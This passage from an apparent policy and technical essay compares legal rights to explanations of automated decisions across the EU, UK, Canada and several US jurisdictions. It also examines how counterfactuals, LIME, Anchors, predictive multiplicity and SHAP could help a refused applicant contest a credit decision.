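The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, even if a human plays a real part in the decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes deciding who qualifies for welfare, scoring people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. In the text published by the European Commission, the affected person need only consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, without first proving the harm. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR, while someone whose caseworker considered a score before reaching his own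 decision might need Article 86.

Article 86 sets no deadline for providing the explanation, and the date from which it applies is open to argument. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the delay does not affect it, and it has applied since August 2, 2026, the general starting date in the original Act.

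Published summaries differ and do not resolve this. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in its guide *Digital Omnibus AI* that anyone who assumes a blanket extension may overlook duties that still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the change more broadly, as moving the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

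Article 86 seems best read as applying from the later date. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, so until it applies, nobody can say for certain which systems the right covers. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them is also postponed, so if Article 86 already applied, people would have a right to ask about systems that nobody had to tell them about.

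Someone refused a benefit in late 2026 could still argue for the literal reading, since a welfare agency can hardly doubt that its eligibility software does something on the list. But it is safer to assume that the right starts on December 2, 2027. Even then, the Act's transitional rules exempt many systems already on the market, unless their design changes significantly, and give public authorities more time to make theirs comply.

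### Reasons on the day the work stops

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) gives delivery riders and drivers who get their work through an app a stronger claim to prompt reasons. If an automated system takes or supports a decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to refuse payment for work done, the platform must give the worker written reasons without being asked. It must do so without undue delay, and no later than the day the decision takes effect. For most other decisions that such a system takes or supports, workers can ask for an explanation, and the platform must provide a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with them.

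The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. A worker who disputes the decision can request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the platform finds that the decision infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is no longer possible, compensate her.

A driver whose account closes on Monday should therefore know why by the end of Monday. That is far better than waiting a month, and it gives her specific reasons to dispute while she still remembers the journeys. But she may still go two weeks without income before the platform answers. If the platform had to give reasons even three days before closing her account, she could point out in time that, for instance, it had confused her with another driver. However, a platform that suspects a driver of assaulting passengers has good reason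 not to let her work three more days, and the directive applies the same deadline to both cases.

EU countries have until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Under general EU law, workers usually cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a driver in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the GDPR or existing national law.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

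Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since early 2026, organizations there may make most solely automated decisions even if none of the three old exceptions applies. They need a stricter justification if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information.

In exchange, the organization must have safeguards that give the person information about significant decisions it has taken about her by solely automated means, and that let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These are close to the EU's list of rights, with an added duty to inform. But the provision does not specify that the information must include reasons or arrive within a set number of days. Because it refers to decisions already taken, a notice sent after the decision takes effect would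 comply. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they decide how much the information must contain, but they don't have to follow it, because the judgment came after Brexit.

Canada's Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess the likely impact of an automated system and publish the result before putting it into service. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

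The department must also announce before making decisions that an automated system will play a part. Afterwards, it must give a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision. At the lowest level, a general account of common results, such as on a web page, is enough. At the higher levels, the explanation comes with the refusal and covers the system's role, the data and the main factors behind the result. Requiring a fuller explanation when the stakes are higher fits the break-even test.

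The directive does not require a department to delay a decision while the person reads the explanation. It is a policy that the government imposes on its own departments, so people have weaker grounds to enforce it than they would with a statute. It also does not bind the provinces, which run most of Canada's ordinary welfare payments.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B. These requirements apply whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender must tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it acts against an existing account, such as by cutting a credit limit, it must notify the customer within 30 days.

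The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards. For lenders that use a points system, one method described in the official commentary on the rule is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people average 65 points for payment history, 50 for income and 40 for length of residence, and the applicant got 60, 30 and 10. Her shortfalls are 5, 20 and 30 points, so length of residence is the main reason and income comes next.

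According to the commentary, the lender may then write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It must name a factor that counted heavily even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. She learns where to look for a mistake, such as a wrong moving date in the lender's records. She does not learn how much the factor counted or what value would have been enough, as she would from the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested. The method also assumes that each factor has its own points. A model like Rotterdam's has no such points, so a lender using one must find the principal reasons another way.

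The delay can be longer than 30 days. A lender may leave the reasons out of the notice and only tell the person that she has a right to request them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 to reply. If a lender cut someone's credit limit on June 1 and both sides used all the time allowed, the reasons would arrive at the end of September. Job applicants do slightly better when the decision is based on a background check, because the employer must send them the report before rejecting them.

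### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions from January 1, 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies if a program's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, which is a much lower threshold than "solely automated".

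A company must give notice before it uses such a program on someone, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the program's part in it, with instructions for finding out more. The person can then ask for the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The statute itself does not require the company to give reasons for the result. It left the details to the state's attorney general, and according to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the draft rules of August 2026 proposed detailed standards for what these disclosures must contain.

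She can also have wrong data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores". A tenant could make a screening company fix the record of an eviction that never happened, but could not use this right to correct a prediction that she would fall behind on the rent. She may also ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence, have the power to change the decision and not simply accept the program's output. The company has to provide this review only so far as it is "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the final rules, which the state adopted on November 19, list factors such as the potential harm to the person and the cost of the review. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must back its refusal with specific evidence.

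The decision takes effect even if the person has not yet been notified. If a landlord rejects a rental applicant on June 1, the notice can lawfully arrive on July 1, after someone else has moved in. A review can then establish that she should have got the apartment, but that is of little use if she has nowhere to move.

The law is weaker than the European rules in other ways. A company may withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person it is doing so, and no authority has to weigh her interest against the company's. She cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general may enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to correct a violation before taking enforcement action.

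The Act covers decisions about public benefits, but it may do little for someone whose benefits are cut. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law told businesses in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, though the department encourages them to comply voluntarily. The Act also excludes technology used for fraud prevention. On the department's reading, a state agency that ran something like MiDAS would owe nothing under the Act to the people it accused, though they would still have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing.

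Enforcement might not begin on January 1 either, because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (November 27, 2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the judge to block the Act. If it does, which is not certain, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

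California's new rules under its consumer privacy law also take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*. California's rules cover fewer systems because they apply only if a company uses a program's output without a human who understands it, analyzes it along with other relevant information and can change the result. They do not cover insurance, government services or businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds.

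Within that narrower field, Californians get more information earlier. The company must tell a person, before or when it collects her data, what kinds of data affect the output, how it uses that output, and how it would decide if she opted out. After the decision, she can ask how the program processed her data, what output it produced, and what the company did with that output.

The opt-out is the only right in any of these laws that lets a person stop the automated part of a decision in advance just by saying no. She then gets whatever alternative process the company has described. That process may be no more accurate, and it does not delay a refusal, but she does not have to challenge a score that nobody can explain. A company can avoid offering the opt-out by providing an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, though that appeal comes after the decision is made. A company need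 not offer either the opt-out or the appeal for some tools that only assess whether an applicant can do a job or a course, provided the tools work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected job applicants will therefore have neither.

The table gives the latest time at which each law allows the person to receive an explanation, with the food-stamp notice for comparison.

| Law | Decisions covered | Latest time for the explanation | Does the decision wait? |
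|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, including a score that a lender draws on strongly | One month after a request, or three if complex | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from a high-risk system in Annex III | No deadline; right probably starts December 2, 2027 | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Account closures, refused pay and similar decisions that a system takes or supports | Day of effect | No, but a human must decide on account closures |
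| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant and solely automated | No fixed deadline; information about the decision, not expressly reasons | No |
| Canada's federal directive | Federal decisions that a system makes or helps to make | With a refusal, at the higher impact levels | No, but a human must decide at the top two levels |
| U.S. credit rules | Credit refusals and cuts, automated or not | 30 days after a completed application or a cut; longer if the person must request reasons | No |
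| Colorado | A program's output materially influences the result | 30 days after the decision | No |
| California | A program substantially replaces human judgment | General account before use; details of the result on request afterwards | No, but some people can opt out of automation first |
| U.S. food stamps (SNAP) | Cuts and terminations for one household | Normally 10 days before the effect | Yes, if the household asks in time |

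## Which evidence can overturn an individual decision

For now, we make the generous assumption that every explanation a bank gives arrives in time and is entirely accurate, and consider what a refused applicant could prove with it.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König trained a single decision tree on German credit records and let it grow to 16 levels of questions. The full dataset covers 1,000 people, each described by 20 features, such as the amount requested and the length of the loan, and labelled a good or bad credit risk. The model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382 and nothing else had been different.

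Greta's case is extreme because the researchers chose the person, among everyone the tree refused, whose result the smallest change would reverse. The tree also performed poorly. It was right about 68 percent of the people it was tested on, and approving everybody would have done slightly better, since 70 percent were good risks. Even so, most people who saw that explanation would probably conclude that the refusal had to be wrong, and it might not be.

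### Two standards for a wrong refusal

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If Greta would have repaid, refusing her was wrong by that standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision normatively incorrect. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is good.

Nobody can know in advance whether Greta will repay, so the bank has to base its decision on how likely she is to. Let r(x) be the share of people with features x who repay, and let t be the bank's threshold. A decision is epistemically correct if the bank approves when r(x) is above t and refuses otherwise. Suppose t is 50 percent. If 60 percent of people with Greta's features repay, refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she would have defaulted. If only 45 percent repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid in full.

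The bank does not know r(x) either. It estimates r(x) with a model, using the features in its records, which may differ from the true ones. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the record is wrong, because the model's estimate is wrong, or because the features leave out something important.

Greta might also object to the bank's aim or its threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside and hold the bank to standards it already accepts, because they expect most of these disputes to end in negotiation rather than court. A weakness of their epistemic standard is that nobody can observe r(x). With 20 features, the data may include no one else whose features all match Greta's, so the bank can only estimate the share of such people who repay, usually with another model.

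### How a program produces an explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted a counterfactual explanation to give the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Most programs now search by trial and error and return a change that is fairly small but not necessarily the smallest. For Greta, the researchers changed one feature at a time, tried every value that occurred in the data, and ran each altered application through the tree. They then put all the features on a common scale and chose the smallest change that led to approval. On that scale, asking for 38 more was a change of about 0.014 standard deviations.

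LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how each feature raises or lowers the model's output for people similar to the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. A program makes up many applications similar to Greta's, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores:

score ≈ w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

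The explanation consists of the weights. Greta's weight for the amount requested was +0.0614, so among applications like hers, asking for more tended to raise the score. The weighted sum only approximates the model's scores, and the average squared gap between the two measures how closely.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that is enough to settle the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. To test a rule, a program generates similar applications that satisfy it and measures the share that get the same decision, which is the rule's precision. If the precision is too low, the program adds a condition and tests again.

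On the same credit data, a simpler tree refused another applicant, and the anchor for that refusal was "a checking account in certain categories and a loan for more than 31 months". The tree refused all 83 people in its training data who met both conditions. The researchers could read this anchor directly off the tree. With a complex model, finding an anchor takes extensive sampling, according to the Alan Turing Institute, and the program must first divide features such as income into bands.

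### Why an absurd explanation may not be enough

Greta could argue from common sense that two applications differing only by 38 in the amount requested should get the same decision, and that asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances. If she is right, at least one of the tree's decisions is wrong, because it refuses one application and approves the other, but the wrong decision may be the approval.

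Freiesleben and colleagues give a counterexample that works roughly as follows. A bank uses a single feature, a number x between 0 and 1, and the true chance that someone repays equals x. The bank wants to approve people whose chance is above 50 percent. Its model is faulty. It estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Compare two applicants:

| x | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
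|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 receives an accurate counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved her at 0.26. She is right that the two applications deserve the same decision, but a corrected model would refuse both, so her refusal stands. The explanation shows that the model made a wrong decision on an application close to hers, which the researchers call "somewhere contestability". Most models make some mistakes close to almost any applicant, so this is a weak reason to overturn her own result.

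A LIME weight with the wrong sign is even weaker evidence. If the weighted sum fits the scores closely enough, the weight shows that the model's estimate is wrong somewhere nearby, but a wrong estimate doesn't necessarily change any decision. For someone at x = 0.60 in the same example, approving them is correct because the model's estimate is 80 percent and the true chance is 60 percent, even though the estimate falls there as the true chance rises.

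Greta's argument is much stronger if the bank would stand by the approval at 1,382. If asking for more never makes repayment likelier, and she is likely enough to repay 1,382, then she is also likely enough to repay 1,344. The bank can avoid this conclusion only by admitting that lending her 1,382 would have been wrong. She can therefore ask the bank which of the two decisions it defends. That seems enough to meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard, so someone should look at her application again, but it doesn't meet their overturn standard.

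If a sound, common-sense rule for approval covers an applicant, her refusal was wrong, and she does not need an anchor to prove it. If an anchor for refusal merely overlaps with such a rule, and the overlap is too large for the anchor's few exceptions to explain, the model has wrongly refused somebody nearby, but not necessarily her. Such rules are rare in lending, because even someone with a very high salary can have heavy debts, but they are common in welfare law. Carlissa Caudill in Tennessee, for instance, needed only proof of her federal disability benefit, regardless of how the program had reached its result.

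### A wrong entry in the record

The simplest evidence for overturning a decision is proof that a feature value was wrong and that correcting it changes the result. Suppose Greta's record includes an unpaid debt belonging to someone else with the same name. (The details of her case from here on are invented.) She proves the debt is not hers, the bank deletes it and runs the application again, and the model approves her. The bank could then justify keeping the refusal only by questioning the model it had used to refuse her.

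This argument relies on the model being right, so it can have odd results. If Greta had asked for 1,382 and a clerk had typed 1,344, correcting the entry would get her the loan, although nobody thinks that asking for more made her a safer borrower. The bank should probably still approve her, since it would have done so if the clerk had typed the number correctly. So a correction can change a decision without making it more sensible. And if the loan is still refused after a correction, the error made no difference to the model's decision, but the refusal may still be wrong.

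Huang and Grote point out that counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find such errors. Aisha, the mortgage applicant in their example, would discover that the bank had the wrong debt ratio only if the explanation happened to mention that ratio. The bank cannot choose the right explanation for her because it does not know which entry is wrong. It is easier to send her the whole record and ask her to check it.

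Some entries are hard to check. Few people in Rotterdam could have confirmed all 315 features that the city's software derived from their files, and a self-employed person's monthly income may have no single correct value. An applicant needs to know whether correcting an error would change the model's output before she spends days collecting proof. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend "what-if" access, which lets her submit a limited number of altered applications and see the output for each. They argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to this.

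### When equally good models disagree

The bank could easily have ended up with a different model. Its developers had to decide how to prepare the data, what type of model to use and how complex to make it, and training often involves random numbers. Different choices can produce a model that is about as accurate overall but makes mistakes about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a set of comparably good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

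Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 62 refuse Greta while 38 approve her. Given her features, either approval or refusal is the epistemically correct decision. If it is approval, 62 models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, 38 are. In either case, a model picked at random has at least a 38 percent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result:

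chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

The estimated lower bound for Greta is therefore 0.38. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend the same measure and call it the conflict ratio. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

The bound of 0.38 applies before anyone knows which model the bank will pick, so it does not mean that Greta's refusal has at least a 38 percent chance of being wrong. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal is wrong only if approval was correct, and the proof does not give the probability of that. If the votes are evidence either way, 62 refusals to 38 approvals slightly favors the refusal. The bound would also be 0.38 if 38 models had refused her and 62 had approved her, although she would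 then have a much better case. A bank that reports the conflict ratio should therefore also report how the models voted.

The proof also assumes that the features are correct. If Greta's record contains someone else's debt, all 100 models use the same wrong entry and may well agree. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) stress in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree and all be wrong, so a unanimous vote should not stop her from contesting the decision on other grounds. The vote is also imprecise with only 100 models, since the share of all comparable models that would approve her could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 48 percent.

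Banks are more likely to dispute the assumption that the models are equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one they found. When they predicted whether people in an American survey had jobs, the best model was right 77.6 percent of the time, so a model that was right 68 percent of the time could qualify. A bank could reasonably object to giving that model an equal vote. If the bank also has good grounds for thinking its own model is better, the bound doesn't apply. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) looks for such grounds in held-out data, the records developers keep out of training. If those records show that some models are worse at judging people like Greta, their votes should count for less.

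A bank could also hide disagreement by choosing models that are too much alike. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so a varied set of good models should have split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 models with different settings on the same sample, and the models disagreed far too little. Just 200 models, each trained on its own random resample of the data, reflected the true level of disagreement much more accurately. Anyone who relies on the votes therefore needs to know how the bank chose the models. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw them at random and without reference to the applicant's features.

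Even with a well-chosen set of models, approvals near the threshold are as arbitrary as refusals. Suppose the bank's model gives Greta a 49 percent chance of repaying and another applicant, Jonas, 51 percent. The 100 models might split 62 to 38 in his favor. If a close vote is enough to overturn Greta's refusal, the bank could withdraw Jonas's loan for the same reason. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) similarly argues that an arbitrary choice between models can lead to arbitrary results for people near the boundary. If the bank reversed only the close refusals, it would in effect lower its threshold, and people just below the new one could make the same complaint.

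This objection is most persuasive when the estimates are close together, say between 45 and 55 percent. The models then give Greta roughly the same chances but place her on different sides of the cutoff. A mistake here is small by the bank's standards, since she is nearly as good a risk as Jonas. The objection is weaker if some models give her 15 percent and others 90, because the bank then knows very little about people like her, and more information might settle the matter. Freiesleben and colleagues treat both situations as grounds for contesting a decision, but only the second gives the bank a strong reason to find out more before it acts.

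Predictive multiplicity is therefore better evidence for reviewing a decision than for reversing it. Frohnapfel and colleagues advise decision-makers to involve a human when the conflict ratio is high. They cannot do this for every disagreement, because about half the people in a well-known dataset of American criminal defendants could then demand a review. A set of 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48 percent of them, and an exhaustive search that found more than two million models raised this only to 52 percent.

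Banerjee and colleagues propose sending a case to a human when the combined result of several models is close to the threshold, or when their outputs vary a lot after small changes to the case. Greta's tree has the second problem, since its decision reverses over an extra 38. In the researchers' experiments, checking several models together missed far fewer mistakes than checking a single model, but sent moderately more cases to reviewers. The researchers assume that reviewers are always right, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

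The votes are also harder to interpret if a loan officer makes the final decision, because she might have refused Greta whichever model the bank had used. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that earlier research generally did not test whether differences between models change people's decisions.

### Facts the model did not have

Greta may have evidence that none of the 20 features covers. Suppose she has signed a contract for a permanent job that starts next month. Among people with her recorded features, 40 percent repay, but among those who also have such a contract, 65 percent do. If the bank requires a 50 percent chance of repayment, the refusal was correct on the recorded features but is wrong once the bank considers the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. Greta can use it without finding a mistake in the record or the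 model.

The case for considering extra information rests on the philosophical principle that people should form beliefs from all the evidence available. It is also supported by a proof that if someone makes the best possible predictions, extra information will not, on average, lead to more wrong decisions. But real loan officers do not make the best possible predictions. An officer may give too much weight to a moving letter, and applicants will leave out information that hurts their case.

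The model has no feature for a job contract, so a person has to judge how much the contract improves Greta's chances of repaying the loan, and Greta has to persuade that person. Even then, some outcomes can't be foreseen. An applicant who seems very unlikely to repay might win the lottery and repay the loan, but no evidence available when she applied could have shown that.

An explanation can help people decide which facts to present. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95 percent of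 the time, he now has a specific reason to think his case is among the 5 percent it gets wrong.

The counterfactual explanation showed Yaojun which pattern to challenge, although it did not show that the prediction was wrong. Similarly, if Greta learned that the bank would have approved her with two years in her current job instead of six months, she could reply that she has worked for the same company for ten years and that it moved her to a subsidiary in the spring. The proofs about nearby errors leave out this benefit of explanations because they combine an explanation only with general rules of thumb, whereas Greta knows particular facts about herself. But she also has to see why those facts matter. Yaojun needed to know about vegan diets, iron and his own illness, and many people know much less about how banks judge credit.

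### Features that should not count

A counterfactual explanation can be enough by itself to contest a decision if it reveals discrimination. Suppose a bank refused Greta a loan but would have approved it if she had been a man and all else were the same. Huang and Grote argue that she could then demand that the bank revoke the refusal. If the bank may not use sex at all, it cannot defend itself by showing that sex helps predict repayment.

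In their view, it does not matter whether sex was the main reason for the refusal, or whether changing it was the smallest change that would have led to approval. Greta's smallest change was to ask for 38 more, so a program that reported only the smallest change would never have shown her the effect of her sex.

Greta's complaint is about her own application. The bank might approve men and women at the same rate and still have refused her because she is a woman. Her case also would not prove that the bank treats women worse in general. Changing her recorded sex to see whether the decision changes can miss discrimination. If the model does not use sex but uses another feature that closely tracks it, the change will not affect the result.

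In other cases, the person needs further facts. Besides showing that a better personality score would have got him an interview, Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, would have had to show that his disorder caused the low score and had little bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the last point, but another applicant with the same score and explanation might not have had any.

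The counterfactuals that reveal discrimination are usually different from those that help someone do better next time. Advice has to be about things Greta can change, such as her debts or the amount she requests. A claim of discrimination is usually about things she cannot easily change, such as her sex, age or race, which a program designed to give practical advice need not mention. "Ask for 1,382" is good advice as long as the bank keeps the same decision tree, though *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that an update to the model can make such advice worthless. The advice would not help her find out whether the bank had refused her because of her sex.

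A bank can exploit this without lying. Many changes might have led to approval, and the bank can tell Greta about the change to her income but not the change to her sex. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this selective disclosure. One proposed remedy is to require the explanation that best helps the person understand why she got the decision. Huang and Grote think this is not enough, because a feature can change a decision without being the main reason for it.

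Testing one suspect feature at a time can also miss discrimination. In another of their examples, an employer's model would still have rejected an applicant if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. With two features, there are three changes to test (race, sex, and both together). With k features that each have two possible values, there are 2^k − 1 changes to test, which is 31 for five features, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

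Huang and Grote see this growth as a serious problem, but for a short list of features it is mainly a problem for anyone who has to test them by hand. A bank's computer could run 1,023 versions of Greta's application through a decision tree very quickly.

More tests will also turn up more reversals that happen by accident. A tree that reverses a decision over an extra 38 might do the same when someone changes the sex on one application, even if it has no general tendency to favor men. Huang and Grote ask for an effect robust enough to justify a review. The bank could check by running the changed application through all 100 models. If most of the 62 that refused Greta would have approved the same application from a man, the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one tree. If only the bank's own tree does this, Greta still has a serious complaint, because that tree decided her application.

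### Letting the affected person choose the tests

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose which changes to test, up to a limit. If the limit were five, Greta might correct her job history in one test, change her recorded sex in another, and save the other three until she had seen the results. This would prevent the bank from picking only the counterfactuals that suit it, and Greta could use what she knows about herself that the bank does not.

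She may still not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows his own habits but can't tell which of them matter until a doctor asks the right questions. They therefore propose providing caseworkers who know the model and have seen earlier disputes, and a short summary of the features the model relies on most. A caseworker could also help her decide whether to test the explanations she finds most likely first or spread her queries across different kinds of features.

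Queries have to be limited because someone with enough of them could closely copy the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. But a limit on each person does not prevent people from pooling their results. If 200 refused applicants have five queries each, they have 1,000 between them. They could use these to copy a simple model and expose the bank's secrets, or to find discrimination that none of them could have found alone, and the bank cannot easily prevent one use without also preventing the other.

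People could also use their queries to game the system. Greta, for example, would learn to ask for 1,382. Huang and Grote expect privileged people to be better able to use such knowledge, which could increase inequality over time. The risk is smaller when the decision-maker verifies the features. An applicant who learns that two years in a job would help her can't falsely claim them if the bank checks with her employer. Tests of race or sex also give people little they can use to get a better result dishonestly.

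Caseworkers would add to the expense, and Huang and Grote do not try to settle how much expense is justified. Decision-makers could save money by offering the queries only for decisions that do serious harm. They could also run the standard checks for discrimination themselves, which would leave the person's few queries for matters only she knows about.

### What a person could get within ten days

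The table shows which evidence someone could obtain if she had ten days between the notice and the decision taking effect, which is the normal period when an American state cuts food stamps.

| Evidence | What it can show | What has to be ready | Available within ten days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her recorded features | An entry is wrong | A copy of the data the model used | Yes, with the notice |
| A rerun with corrected data | The error changed the result | The same version of the model, and proof of the correct value | Usually, if she can get the proof |
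| Counterfactuals, LIME or Anchors | Where to look for a mistake | Access to the model | Yes |
| Tests of suspect features | Possible discrimination | A list of features that should not count | Yes, if the list is short |
| Votes of comparable models | The result depended on the choice of model | A set of models already trained | Yes, if the decision-maker stored them |
| Overruling evidence | New facts change the right decision | A person with the authority to weigh them | Depends on the documents and the staff |

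A computer can produce most of this evidence quickly if the decision-maker has prepared for it. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest storing a small number of alternative models in advance. They used 253 in their main test on survey data, and running one more person's data through a stored set takes little time. If the decision-maker trained the models only after a complaint, the two sides could easily spend the ten days arguing over which models were equally good.

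The record should come with the notice, because the person needs time to check it and may have to get proof from an employer or another agency. The decision-maker can send the results of its standard tests in the same letter.

With a suspension, someone in Elder's position could have kept her home care while the state showed her the recorded answers, corrected any mistakes and reran the assessment.

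The evidence needed to overturn a decision may take much longer than ten days to collect. Greta can send her job contract the same afternoon, but someone who disputes an assessment of her disability may have to wait weeks for a medical examination. A note from her doctor explaining why the assessment is probably wrong might not overturn it, but could still meet the triggering standard. The agency could then extend the suspension until after the examination.

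## Whether an explanation shows what the model did

Suppose the bank tells Greta that it refused her mainly because she had been in her job for only six months. She spends a week getting her employer to confirm that she has worked there for ten years. The bank corrects the record and refuses her again, because its model had hardly used how long she had been in her job. The explanation was unfaithful, meaning that it did not reflect what had produced the refusal. Greta could not have noticed, because a short time in a job is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan. Whether anyone else could have noticed depends on the kind of model the bank uses.

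### From a points table to a language model

A points table is the easiest model to check. Suppose a bank gives 10 points for each 1,000 of monthly income and 4 points for each year in a job. It can send Greta the table, and she can add up her own score. If her total differs from the bank's, either the table or the record is wrong.

Rotterdam's model used 500 decision trees, too many to sum up in a short, exact reason. But it always gave the same score for the same features, so anyone with the model could test it by changing one feature and rerunning it.

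A deep network is even harder to interpret. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. Unlike the questions in a decision tree, which are about named things such as days at an address, these numbers have no names, and researchers have to experiment to find out what, if anything, they represent. It is still possible to change an input and rerun the network.

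A language model is a deep network that has learned to continue text. Given Elder's whole file, including a nurse's notes, it could write a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons. The model generates both by predicting text, so the reasons may not describe what led to the recommendation, even though they make it seem easier to challenge than a bare score. Reruns are also less conclusive, because language models usually generate each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same file.

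### How SHAP divides up a score

For models that nobody can read directly, decision-makers often use post hoc explanations, which a separate program produces after the model has given its output. Two methods for producing them are LIME and SHAP. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a model's output among the features, using a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

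SHAP starts from the model's average output for a reference population. It then puts in the person's own features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. For the features it has not yet put in, it uses the values of people in the reference population. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

contribution of feature i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

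Here S is the set of features that came before i, and v is the model's average output once those features have the person's values.

Suppose a model gives the reference population an average 60 percent chance of repaying. Adding only Greta's income lowers the figure to 50 percent, adding only her time in the job lowers it to 55, and adding both lowers it to 30. Income lowers the figure by 10 points if added first and by 25 if added second, so its contribution is the average, −17.5. Time in the job lowers it by 5 or 20, which averages −12.5. Together they account for the whole drop of 30 points. With 20 features there are about 2.4 quintillion orders in which to add them, so programs estimate the average or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

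The result depends on the reference population, even for a points table. Suppose Greta earns 2,000 a month, has been in her job for one year, and applies to the bank with the table above. Her SHAP contributions are then simply the points by which she differs from the average:

| Reference population | Average income | Average years in job | Contribution of income | Contribution of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
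| All applicants | 3,500 | 2 | −15 | −4 |
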